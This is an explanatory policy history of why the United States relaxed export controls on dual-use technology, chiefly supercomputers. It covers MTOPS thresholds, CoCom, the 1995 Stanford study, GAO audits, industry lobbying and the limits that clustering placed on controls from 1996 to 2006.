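# Why governments have relaxed controls on access to technology: supercomputers, encryption, satellites and AI chips

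## How governments restrict access to a technology, and what could lead them to stop

An access control is a legal or technical limit on who may obtain or use a technology. The most familiar kind is the export licence, which a company must get from its government before selling a listed product abroad. The US military once used a technical limit, deliberately making GPS less accurate for civilians. Governments impose such limits mostly to keep a military advantage or to slow the spread of weapons, and their own exporters bear much of the cost.

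Governments also relax these limits, which here means making any change that lets more people obtain a controlled technology or obtain it on easier terms. Since the 1990s the United States has relaxed controls on supercomputers, encryption, communications satellites, satellite imagery, civilian GPS and, in 2025, AI chips. The reasons are often disputed, because foreign competition, lobbying or a new view of the danger could each lead to the same decision.

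### Licences and lists

Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they have civil uses as well as uses in war, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. A fast computer, for example, can forecast the weather or help design a nuclear warhead. The definition comes from *Part 730* of the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls.

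The United States keeps two main export control lists. The State Department runs one of them, the Munitions List, which covers military items. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2019), an item counts as a defence article if it meets the list's criteria or matches the performance of something on it. Lehigh University advises exporters to search the Munitions List first and warns that goods designed or modified for military or space use will probably need a licence.

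The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the other list, the Commerce Control List, which is more flexible. It has ten categories, among them computers, telecommunications and information security, and navigation. An exporter finds the product's entry, which gives technical specifications and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, which *Part 738* lays out as a grid of countries and reasons for control. A cross where the two meet means that the sale needs a licence, unless one of several standing exceptions applies. Separate rules can require a licence because of the customer or the intended use, whatever the chart shows. Even so, BIS says that only "a relatively small percentage" of exports under these rules require a licence application.

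The destination of an export matters as much as the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups, listed in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A consists largely of countries that belong to international control arrangements. Countries in Group B get favourable treatment for certain sensitive exports. Group D covers countries that raise particular concerns, and Group E covers those under the strictest limits, such as Iran and North Korea. In May 2019, BIS moved Venezuela from Group B to the part of Group D for national security concerns, which made some goods harder to export to Venezuela (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019).

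Many entries on the list apply only to products above a set performance level, called a threshold. Until 2006, the threshold for computers was measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which measures a machine's potential speed but is a poor guide to its speed on any particular job. A threshold makes it clear to exporters which products are controlled, but a fixed one quickly becomes outdated, because it covers more ordinary products every year as they get faster.

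When an exporter does apply, BIS shares the decision with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department may recommend approving the application, denying it or returning it without action, and disagreements go up through a dispute process, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The outcome also depends heavily on the officials' starting point. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve.

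### CoCom and its successor

A government's refusal to export a technology achieves little if its allies will sell the buyer the same thing. During the Cold War, Western governments dealt with this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Galeev and Sastry recount in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom was founded in 1949 and never had a treaty. It kept lists of arms, industrial equipment and atomic technologies. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint*, a member needed the consent of all the others to export a listed item to the Soviet bloc, so the United States could veto its allies' sales.

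CoCom's rules were stricter on paper than in practice. Of its 17 members, only the United States controlled re-exports, the onward sale of goods that had already left the country. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with restricted machine-tool controls, which helped make its submarines quieter. The United States punished both companies. According to Galeev and Sastry, this was the only evasion case to which it responded strongly.

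CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to end it because they felt its East-West focus no longer suited the post-Cold War world, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's account of its own origins, members kept applying the CoCom lists nationally until the new body, with 33 founding states, introduced its own lists in November 1996. Wassenaar is voluntary, and the Arms Control Association notes that its members have no veto over one another. After 1994, an American refusal was therefore less likely to keep a buyer from getting the goods elsewhere.

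### How a control gets looser

Raising a threshold is the simplest method. In January 1996, the US government lifted the general licensing level for computers from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS. The *Export Administration Act of 1979*, as later amended, was the basis for the Commerce Department's dual-use rules. It allowed the department to raise performance levels every year, so that licence requirements fell away as products became obsolete for security purposes. A higher threshold need not mean a more generous policy. If ordinary computers double in speed and the threshold also doubles, the control covers roughly the same part of the market as before.

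A government can also move an item to a less restrictive control list. The United States transferred commercial communications satellites from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's in 2014, and certain firearms and ammunition in March 2020. These items are still controlled, but their exporters can now use the Commerce list's exceptions and are subject to rules that vary by country.

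Other changes leave the list alone and alter how officials review applications. A presumption of denial may give way to case-by-case review, or even to a presumption of approval. In one small example, the amended Act applied a "presumption of approval" to goods going to a trade show in China, provided that the American exporter kept ownership and brought them home afterwards. Officials can also loosen the terms of individual licences, and outsiders may never hear of it. Officials at other departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard provisions.

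Non-enforcement is even harder to detect, because the rule remains law and no agency announces that it has stopped applying it. According to Galeev and Sastry, Western governments did not enforce CoCom controls against most evasions. Repeal, by contrast, is public and usually complete. One amendment to the Export Administration Act gave the government six months to remove medical instruments and equipment, with some exceptions, from national security controls.

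### Five possible drivers

Foreign availability is the most exactly defined driver, because Congress defined it in law. The amended Act barred the President from controlling goods that were "available without restriction from sources outside the United States", in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, "so as to render the controls ineffective in achieving their purposes". The President could keep a control if dropping it would harm national security or foreign policy. To keep a national security control, the President had to negotiate with the supplier countries to cut off the supply. If the supply continued after six months, or eighteen with an extension, the licence requirement lapsed.

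Congress replaced most of this Act in 2018, but the procedure was still in the regulations in June 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 768* sets four tests: a country must be able to obtain the item, the source must be outside the US, the quantity must be sufficient, and the quality must be comparable. For a country under national security controls, "sufficient" means enough to meet its military needs, so a handful of foreign machines would not be enough. BIS exempts one group of products, the encryption items that moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce list in 1996.

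A country's own products are uncontrollable when they are so numerous, so small or so easy to resell that tracking them costs more than the government will pay. According to a Stanford University study of supercomputers cited in GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), uncontrollability depends on how hard the machines are to control and how much government and industry are willing to spend on controlling them. This differs from foreign availability, where a rival sells the buyer an equivalent, because the buyer gets an American machine through resellers or third countries.

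Foreign availability and leakage are easily confused, but they call for different remedies. Diplomacy may end foreign availability, because the rival's government can be persuaded to restrict its own exporters. It does much less about an American computer that a dealer has already resold twice. The remedies for leakage are better records, inspections or changes to the product. Leakage is also not a clear reason to relax controls. In the *Export Administration Act of 1979* as first passed, Congress told regulators to pay attention to the difficulty of stopping diversion and not to assume that effective safeguards were possible, which reads as an argument for caution about what to sell in the first place.

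The Commerce Department itself blurred the distinction between foreign availability and worldwide availability. In successive annual reports, it had told Congress that the key to effective computer controls was to set them above "foreign availability". By August 1998, when GAO auditors challenged its supercomputer policy, it was writing about what was widely available throughout the world, which includes American machines already abroad. GAO's companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), objected to the switch and kept to the statutory meaning of foreign availability. The two concepts do overlap somewhat, though. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then a separate agency, told the same auditors that the United States helps create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

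Defensive maturity means that protection against misuse has improved enough for wider access to do less harm. The technology may be as powerful as ever, but the likely victims can now detect, block or recover from an attack. For example, if shops can spot forged banknotes cheaply, a government has less reason to worry about who owns a good colour printer.

Risk reassessment is a new official estimate of how much harm wider access would do. It may concern the product, as when analysts conclude that a weapons programme gains little from faster computers, or the buyer, as when a hostile state becomes friendly. The end of CoCom was largely a reassessment of the buyers.

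Industry pressure means companies trying to get a control loosened because they lose business under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* summarises their usual argument that controls reduce competitiveness, market share and jobs, and that a weaker industry eventually weakens national security. Companies often apply this pressure openly. The amended Act entitled exporters to ask for higher thresholds on goods eligible for certain multiple-export licences and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to answer. It also set up advisory committees, with industry members, that could certify foreign availability directly to Congress.

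### What evidence would tell the drivers apart

Five questions help explain why a government relaxed a control: who proposed the change, what studies came before it, what officials said at the time, whether a substitute protection already existed, and whether the timing fits the explanation.

| Driver | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive maturity | A working safeguard existed before the change, and officials relied on it | The safeguard came later, or nobody had tested it |
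| Foreign availability | A study named foreign suppliers and compared their output and quality; their sales began before the change | The foreign suppliers' governments restricted the same goods, or US companies had lost no sales |
| Uncontrollability | Officials had counted how many units went astray and estimated the cost of tracking them | Officials asserted leakage without data, or ignored cheaper ways to track |
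| Industry pressure | Companies asked first, and the final rule resembled their request | Security agencies proposed the change, or companies showed little interest |
| Risk reassessment | A new threat assessment came before the change and gave a lower estimate | No agency made an assessment, or the latest one gave a higher estimate |

The row on uncontrollability follows a standard that GAO set out in 1998. GAO held that a realistic finding that a technology is uncontrollable needs actual data, an estimate of enforcement costs, and a comparison with alternatives, such as revised procedures that might make the control last longer.

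None of these signs is decisive. A manufacturer's petition may reflect industry pressure, but manufacturers are also the most likely to notice a foreign rival. Under the amended Act, Commerce had to accept an exporter's written claims of foreign availability if reasonable evidence supported them and no reliable evidence contradicted them. This evidence could include foreign catalogues and trade articles. A company's self-interest is therefore a poor guide to whether its claim was true, and it is more useful to check whether the foreign product was on sale, in what numbers and to whom.

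If no agency assessed the threat before the government relaxed a control, a lower estimate of the danger is a poor explanation of the decision, though the danger may in fact have been small. Officials may skip a study because nothing requires one. GAO noted about the 1996 computer decision that the President can revise controls without any analysis of foreign availability.

Officials' stated reasons need the same care. An official who wants to help exporters has a strong incentive to cite foreign competition or the futility of control, since both sound better than lobbying. Officials may also be unable to mention secret intelligence about a threat. Statements made before a decision, especially internal ones, deserve more weight than a defence officials wrote after critics complained.

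Several drivers can also work together. Suppose a foreign company launches a rival product, American manufacturers lose orders and complain, and the complaint prompts an agency to reassess a danger it had not examined for years. An official could truthfully cite foreign availability, industry pressure or risk reassessment as the reason for relaxing the controls. To compare their importance, it helps to ask whether the government would have made the same decision without each one. If it had turned down the same companies for years until the rival product appeared, the rival product probably mattered more than the lobbying.

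## Supercomputers to 1996: the Stanford study and the first large increases

Supercomputers are a useful first case because the US government commissioned a study before it relaxed its controls in January 1996, and GAO audited the decision in 1998. The change was also large. In 1993 the government treated any computer rated at 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer. By early 1996 a civilian buyer in China could get a computer rated at up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence.

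### Why governments controlled fast computers

Fast computers let engineers replace some physical tests with calculation. Nuclear weapons designers can estimate how a device will behave without exploding it, and aircraft designers can work out how a shape will reflect radar before they build it. Codebreakers can use the same machines to try huge numbers of possible keys. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the study the government commissioned from Stanford University, President George H. W. Bush told Congress in 1992 that the United States controlled these computers because of their relevance to codes, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare.

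Nuclear weapons caused the most worry. Senator John Glenn warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without exploding a device, as Johnston recounts in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998). Goodman and colleagues thought this fear was partly misplaced. The designers of the first American bombs had only mechanical calculators, and by 1995 a personal computer was enough to design a basic weapon. More advanced designs required both a computer of at least 1,500 MTOPS and data from test explosions. Without that data, no computer then available was likely to be enough.

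Governments needed a single measure of speed to decide which machines to control. In June 1990, CoCom's members adopted composite theoretical performance, which is expressed in MTOPS. The formula starts with how fast a machine's processors can carry out different kinds of operation. It then adjusts for word length, the number of bits the machine handles at once, and takes some account of how fast data moves inside it. A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip, a fast home machine in 1998, scored about 408 MTOPS.

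The formula does not account for software or the task, so it could overstate a machine's military value. For example, Goodman and colleagues reported that computers built from many linked processors were only 10% efficient at analysing signals from a new type of towed sonar.

### From 195 to 1,500 MTOPS

The United States and Japan, the main suppliers of the fastest machines, had coordinated their exports since 1984. At first they worked from a list of about ten named models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS. To buy a machine above the threshold, customers in many countries had to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance or software that recorded how they used the machine.

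By 1993 some workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, had passed the 195 MTOPS threshold, so their makers were subject to rules meant for supercomputer companies. Early that year, when President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a Californian workstation maker, an employee challenged him to raise the limit.

The industry had lobbied for looser rules during the 1992 election campaign, and Johnston describes how it continued to do so in 1993. In June an executive of Sun Microsystems complained that American companies were losing sales to Taiwanese and Korean manufacturers outside CoCom. The American Electronics Association argued that the controls were futile because a customer could fit a new circuit board to a mid-range workstation, like "a Lego set", and turn it into a supercomputer. In September a government committee on trade promotion proposed a threshold of 2,000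 MTOPS, ten times the old one.

After talks with Japan, the government set the threshold at 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994, lower than the companies had wanted. Johnston attributes the lower figure to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had lobbied hard against 2,000.

Manufacturers soon asked for controls to be relaxed further. Sun told Congress in May 1994 that its products had an average life of 18 months, so a slow licence decision could take up much of a model's time on the market. The Council on Competitiveness, a pro-trade group, estimated that American companies lost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the remaining computer controls. Companies also often cited the case of Cray, the leading supercomputer maker, which applied in 1990 to sell a machine to India. By the time the deal collapsed in 1993, India had built its own supercomputer and was marketing it in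 competition with Cray's.

Opponents of relaxation drew the opposite lesson from the Indian case. They told Johnston that India had built its own machine because no other country would sell it one, so Cray had not lost the sale to a foreign rival. They also believed the delay had held back India's covert work on nuclear weapons. The case is therefore weak evidence of foreign availability in 1990, although it suggests that refusing a sale can encourage a new competitor.

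Industry pressure clearly affected the timing of these changes. Goodman and colleagues, whose study the government funded, observed that officials tended to put off reviews until "a great deal of contentious pressure builds up from industry". The Stanford study examined whether the companies were right about the technology.

### The Stanford study's two bounds

The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored the study in 1995 and gave Goodman and colleagues about three months. The study began with three conditions that any computer threshold must meet. Some important military tasks must require a fast computer, some hostile or worrying countries must be able to carry out those tasks, and the government must be able to control the machines. If any of these is false, the control is pointless or unworkable.

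They turned these conditions into a range of possible thresholds. The lower bound was the rating of the most powerful computer that governments could no longer control, or of the best machine already available in the countries of concern, whichever was higher. The upper bound was the computing power needed for the least demanding military tasks above that level. A threshold below the lower bound would restrict machines that buyers could get anyway, and one above the upper bound would allow military uses that the government could still prevent. If the two bounds met, there would be no sensible threshold.

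American products set the lower bound for controls in 1995. Russia, China and India had all built fast machines by linking many slower processors, but American companies were now building such machines with better chips and selling thousands of them. The Stanford study used six factors to judge which machines could not be controlled.

| Factor | Why it makes a computer harder to control |
|---|---|
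| Size | A small machine needs no special room or cooling and is easy to move |
| Age | Owners replace machines after a few years, and the maker may lose track of the old ones |
| Scalability | An owner can buy a small version and add processors later |
| Number sold | A company can follow a dozen machines but not tens of thousands |
| Sales channels | When resellers handle the sale, no single company sees the whole route to the customer |
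| Entry price | Below about $500,000, many universities and company departments can afford one |

Scalability mattered most for the threshold. In March 1994, a Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the full 18. A customer could buy the small version, which fell below the threshold, and later add the rest of the processors without the company's help or knowledge.

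The Stanford study then assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first went on sale, once many were in use and a second-hand market had formed. On that assumption, the lower bound was about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995 and would reach 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. These results are usually summarized as showing that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. The forecast depends heavily on the two-year assumption. The study acknowledged that one year might be more accurate for some models, which would have raised the lower bound sooner.

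For the upper bound, the researchers reviewed about 700 Defense Department computing projects and interviewed some of the engineers. They asked what the least powerful computer that could do each job was, and it was often far less powerful than the one the engineers had used. For example, Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189 MTOPS mainframe, but its senior scientists estimated that 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. The researchers found one group of demanding tasks, including radar imaging and the development of acoustic sensors, that started at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, which included weather forecasting for military operations, started at about 10,000.

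This left a usable range of roughly 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS. A threshold near the bottom would be out of date within about a year, while one near 7,000 would last through 1996 and give up control over very few additional military uses. The Stanford study found little reason to go higher yet, because the likely harm to security outweighed the commercial gain.

They also found that most military computing had already fallen below the lower bound. Codebreaking could no longer justify controls, because many ordinary computers can easily share the search for a key. They still expected an adversary to use an American computer against American lives sooner or later, but thought that export controls could do little to prevent it. They therefore argued for relaxation mainly on the grounds that the computers could not be controlled. They also gave a lower estimate of what the computers contributed, but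 only in a few areas, such as basic nuclear weapons.

### The rules of January 1996

Clinton announced the new policy in October 1995, and it took effect in January 1996. It divided countries into four tiers based on criteria such as their weapons programmes, their own export controls and their relations with the United States. GAO set out the requirements as follows.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
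|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland, South Africa and Latin American states | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers or those linked to weapons of mass destruction; above 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | A near-total embargo |

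The rules also made exporters responsible for deciding whether a buyer was civilian. A company that judged a Chinese customer to be civilian could ship a 6,000 MTOPS computer without asking the government, although it had to keep records and report the sale. This change may have mattered as much as the higher thresholds, because the government sometimes had information about foreign buyers that companies lacked.

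Two of the limits closely match figures in the Stanford study. The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS was near the level the authors expected to become uncontrollable by 1997, and the tier 2 limit of 10,000 was where their second group of military tasks began. The military limit of 2,000 was less than half the level they considered controllable. When GAO asked officials how they had chosen it, they could neither explain the figure nor produce any documents about it.

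At least two explanations are possible. The trade promotion committee had proposed 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, so officials may have returned to an old number. A low limit can also be useful even when it cannot stop a determined buyer from getting a machine, because it makes the government examine direct sales to weapons laboratories. Goodman and colleagues had suggested that a strict threshold could trigger closer investigation. No published record shows that either consideration decided the matter.

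### GAO's audits and the replies

GAO concluded in September 1998 that the study lacked evidence for its central claim. Goodman and colleagues had gathered market information from manufacturers, but they had not counted diverted machines or estimated the cost of preventing diversion. Some of their factors were also vague. For example, they reported that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines.

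This criticism is largely fair. Goodman and colleagues wrote that Cray and Silicon Graphics were confident they still knew where nearly all of the relevant machines were. However, the companies could not know whether customers had added processors. This is a good argument that buyers could evade a threshold based on a computer's power at the time of sale, but a weaker one that nobody could keep the machines out of a particular country.

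Evidence that buyers were upgrading machines is mixed. Johnston cites reports from June 1997 that China had bought computers of about 1,900 MTOPS and fitted extra boards to take them well over 2,000. When GAO asked government agencies, they provided no evidence that any country of concern had done this in breach of the rules. A follow-up Stanford paper of April 1998, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, discussed a proposal to judge each computer by the highest performance it could reach, so that buyers would gain nothing by buying a less powerful one and upgrading it. GAO took the proposal as a sign that changes in procedure could make the machines controllable again.

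GAO's other main criticism was that nobody had assessed the threat. The government had asked the Stanford team to examine what countries of concern could do with fast computers, but the team covered only American military uses. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not systematically collect the necessary data. The Defense Department did not assess the threat either, and the official then responsible for counterproliferation said the department had not been told to. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how such computers could help foreign nuclear programmes, but the Commerce Department said this information played no part in the decision.

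Foreign competition was also a poor justification. In its companion report, GAO found that American companies dominated sales abroad and had lost no tier 3 sales to foreign rivals. Two of the three Japanese competitors reported no tier 3 sales, and the third gave only regional figures. A German company had made a few such sales, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan and Germany had similar controls. American officials put China's known machines at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, and one said Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000.

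These findings count more against the companies' complaints about foreign rivals than against the Stanford study. Goodman and colleagues had also found that foreign machines lagged behind, and they based their lower bound on American computers that buyers could get second-hand or through resellers.

The Commerce Department defended the decision on four grounds: rapid technical change, wide availability, limited controllability and limited military need. It called the old policy "a relic of the Cold War" and argued that computers alone would not improve a country's military industry. When GAO asked for research to support this claim, Commerce could cite only the Stanford study. The claim also conflicted with the Defense Department's own list of critical technologies, which described fast computing as important to modern warfare and to weapons of mass destruction.

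The Defense Department replied that the Stanford study had been only one of many sources and that the department had considered the risks in 1995. GAO reviewed the four sources that officials named and found that the officials relied consistently only on the Stanford study when explaining the decision. However, the National Security Council refused to show GAO the data and analyses that agencies had used to reach their final decision, so the agencies may have had better reasoning than the auditors saw, including for the 2,000 figure.

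The Stanford study acknowledged that it had been done in little time and with poor data, and it recommended a fuller study of military uses and a review of the threshold at least once a year. Much of the fault therefore lies with the officials who treated a three-month study as sufficient. GAO did not show that the new thresholds were wrong. Its witness told senators, in a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), that the auditors had examined how the government reached its decision and had not tried to determine the right level.

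### Exports after the change

The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for fast computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997, according to GAO. Exports rose over the same period from 301 machines to 3,330, even though the later count left out machines below 2,000 MTOPS. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not account for all of these changes, and computers were also getting faster.

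Most of the new business came from the less controversial part of the reform, exports to friendly countries. Only 220 of the 3,967 machines exported between January 1996 and September 1997 went to tier 3 countries. China received 77 of the 220, none of them under an individual licence. American officials could do little to check on these computers, because China had not allowed inspections after delivery, though it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998. Where inspections did take place, they usually confirmed only where a machine was, not how its owner used it.

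The worst failures were in Russia. GAO reported that 17 American computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

Johnston also describes a sale by Silicon Graphics. The US government had turned down requests from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to sell fast computers to Russia's atomic energy ministry. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had obtained several from Silicon Graphics anyway, for the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory. Press reports put their capability at about 4,500 MTOPS. The company said Russian officials had told it the machines were for environmental science, and its chief executive admitted to "serious judgmental errors". A 1995 Commerce Department directory had listed the customer as a nuclear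 weapons design facility, and the laboratory's website described its work on nuclear explosives.

The 1996 rules did not permit this sale, since a weapons laboratory needed a licence for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. But they made the mistake easier, because the earlier rules had required a licence for any Russian buyer of a computer that powerful, and officials would have had a chance to recognise the buyer's name. Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that required ten days' notice of every tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS and slowed future changes to that threshold.

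The House Committee on National Security also asked for the threat assessments that were missing in 1995. The Defense Department had not finished its study by September 1998, but the Energy Department had completed one on nuclear weapons that June, almost two and a half years after the rules changed. According to GAO, the Energy study found that a computer's value depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the country had good test data. China's programme would benefit most, particularly if a ban on nuclear tests made simulation the main way to check a design. Russia would benefit less because it had already done so many tests, though fast computers could increase its confidence in its existing weapons. A country new to nuclear weapons could manage with personal computers.

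India and Pakistan carried out underground nuclear tests in May 1998, only weeks before the Energy Department finished its assessment. The department judged that data from the tests might let both countries make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. That whole range was below the level that Goodman and colleagues had considered controllable three years earlier. If they were right, a stricter threshold would have done little to keep such computers from either country, even if the tests had made the machines more useful.

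## Supercomputers from 1999 to 2006: clustering and the repeated raising of thresholds

Congress tried to slow the relaxation of computer controls in November 1997, after reports that American supercomputers had reached nuclear weapons laboratories in Russia and military sites in China. The limits then did not change until July 1999. Over the next two and a half years, Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush raised them five times for tier 3, the group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Officials argued that ordinary computers had become powerful enough to reach the limits. GAO, which reviewed most of the increases, repeatedly found that officials had not done the analysis that Congress required.

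### What Congress required

Clinton twice threatened a veto but signed the new rules on 18 November 1997 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). The industry had also opposed them. Ed Black, president of the trade association CCIA, argued in *Don’t Turn Back the Clock on Computer Exports* (1997) that it was futile to control technology the government had judged widely available two years earlier.

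The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any agency objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to check every such computer after delivery.

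The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS notice level only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover the foreign availability of computers between the old and new levels, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. The President could still immediately raise the separate level at which civilian buyers needed a licence, and Clinton did so in 1999 and 2000.

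Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, had warned that the notices "could create a bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, countered in *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* that companies were exporting only about two affected computers a week. The real number was higher but not overwhelming. Exporters proposed 938 sales between February 1998 and March 1999, or about 16 a week, according to GAO testimony in the House Committee on Armed Services hearing *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (1999).

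The agencies let 828 of these sales go ahead and required licence applications for 101, mostly because the buyer might be involved in military or weapons work. Commerce approved 16 of the 101, denied six and returned 79 without action, which effectively blocked those sales. In nine of the 101 cases, the buyer had received American computers without a licence before the law took effect. The notices therefore corrected a weakness in the 1996 rules, which had left exporters to judge their own customers. They did so even for computers that, according to the Stanford study, were impossible to keep from a determined buyer.

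The checks after delivery worked less well. Commerce completed 104 of the 390 checks required for fiscal 1998, and almost two-thirds of the remaining checks were for computers in China. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700 checks. A Commerce official said this figure included computers no longer advanced enough to be worth controlling.

### Five increases in thirty months

The table shows the level above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to tier 3. The figures come from GAO's reviews and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress.

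| Date of change | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS, from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 12,500 MTOPS, from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, from March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, from March 2002 |
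| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold between January 1996 and January 2002, doubling about every 15 months on average. The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold over the same period, doubling about every 11 months. Neither limit changed for the first three and a half years. From July 1999, the civilian limit doubled about every six months.

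By the industry's rule of thumb, chips double in power every 18 months. At that rate, a limit of 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 would have reached 112,000 by January 2002. The actual limit went higher, partly because officials began to base it on larger machines. In July 1999 they based it on a forthcoming computer with eight Intel Pentium processors, and in January 2002 on one with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. Between the two, the rating of a single processor rose nearly fourfold, from 1,750 to about 6,500 MTOPS, and the number of processors quadrupled. Faster chips therefore account for only about half of the doublings after July 1999, and the decision to release bigger computers accounts for the rest.

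When Clinton raised the limit in January 2001, he said he supported ending the controls altogether and had kept them only because the 1998 law required them. He advised the incoming Bush administration to seek its repeal. The House of Representatives rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

### Ordinary processors and the computer makers' campaign

By late 1999 the rules had begun to cover home computers. GAO listed two new processors that exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS notice level on their own: Motorola's G4, at 2,469 MTOPS, and AMD's Athlon, at 2,130. Apple used the G4 in a personal computer. Dan Hoydysh, a lobbyist for the computer company Unisys, told senators that Apple could not sell it in more than 50 countries until January 2000, when the 180-day wait ended.

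That claim, in *Prepared Testimony of Dan Hoydysh* (2000), was somewhat overstated. The law allowed sales to civilian buyers if no agency objected within ten days. But Apple would have had to give notice of each sale, and Commerce would have had to inspect each computer after delivery, requirements that made little sense for a product meant for homes and offices.

Hoydysh co-chaired the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, whose members included Apple, Dell, IBM, Intel and Sun. The heads of Hewlett-Packard and Unisys announced the coalition in its *U.S. Computer Industry Forms Coalition On Computer Export Control Policy*. In March 1999 senior executives of 11 companies wrote to Clinton asking for higher limits, and the coalition publicised the letter in *U.S. Computer Coalition Urges President to Update Computer Export Controls* (1999). Clinton announced the first increase four months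 later. When the second came in February 2000, IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, called it "only a short-term fix" in the coalition's *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export Control Proposal* (2000).

Hoydysh was unusually frank about the campaign in an August 2000 research interview, recorded as *Advocate Summary*. Chief executives came to Washington twice a year to meet officials and members of Congress. The coalition hired consultants for their connections, and its member companies donated to politicians. Asked whether the donations affected how members of Congress responded, Hoydysh said, "It's the only thing", then added that some had computer plants in their districts and others wanted to support the industry. He already knew the 28,000 MTOPS figure that the government was about to announce.

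The coalition had first sought to repeal the 1998 law, but the armed services committees resisted, so it settled for a shorter wait. In May 2000 the House voted 415 to 8 to cut the wait from 180 days to 60. Floyd Spence, who had co-written the original provision, supported the change, which became law that October.

The companies had a reasonable case for relaxing controls on computers with only a few processors. Hoydysh cited a market forecast that in 2000 manufacturers would sell more than 4.3 million computers with room for two processors, over 500,000 with room for four and over 125,000 with room for eight. Intel had more than 50,000 authorised dealers. Foreign companies such as NEC and Siemens could buy the same chips and build comparable machines, and the US government did little to stop the chips from reaching tier 3 countries directly. GAO told senators that by February 2000 civilian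 buyers in China and Russia could import processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS without a licence.

Buyers could assemble a small multiprocessor computer from parts, so requiring a licence for the finished product was unlikely to stop them. This was closer to uncontrollability than to foreign availability in the strict sense, because most of the chips were American. It was partly the result of Washington's decision to leave the components largely uncontrolled.

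### How clustering undermined limits on single machines

Buyers could also link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster, which offered far more computing power than any one of them. The user connects ordinary computers, each below the limit, with standard network cards and switches, and installs software, some of it free on the internet, that lets them exchange data. A programmer then divides the problem into parts that the computers can work on at the same time. In a weather forecast, for example, each computer might calculate conditions over one small area, then send the results at its borders to the computers handling the neighbouring areas before they all begin the next step.

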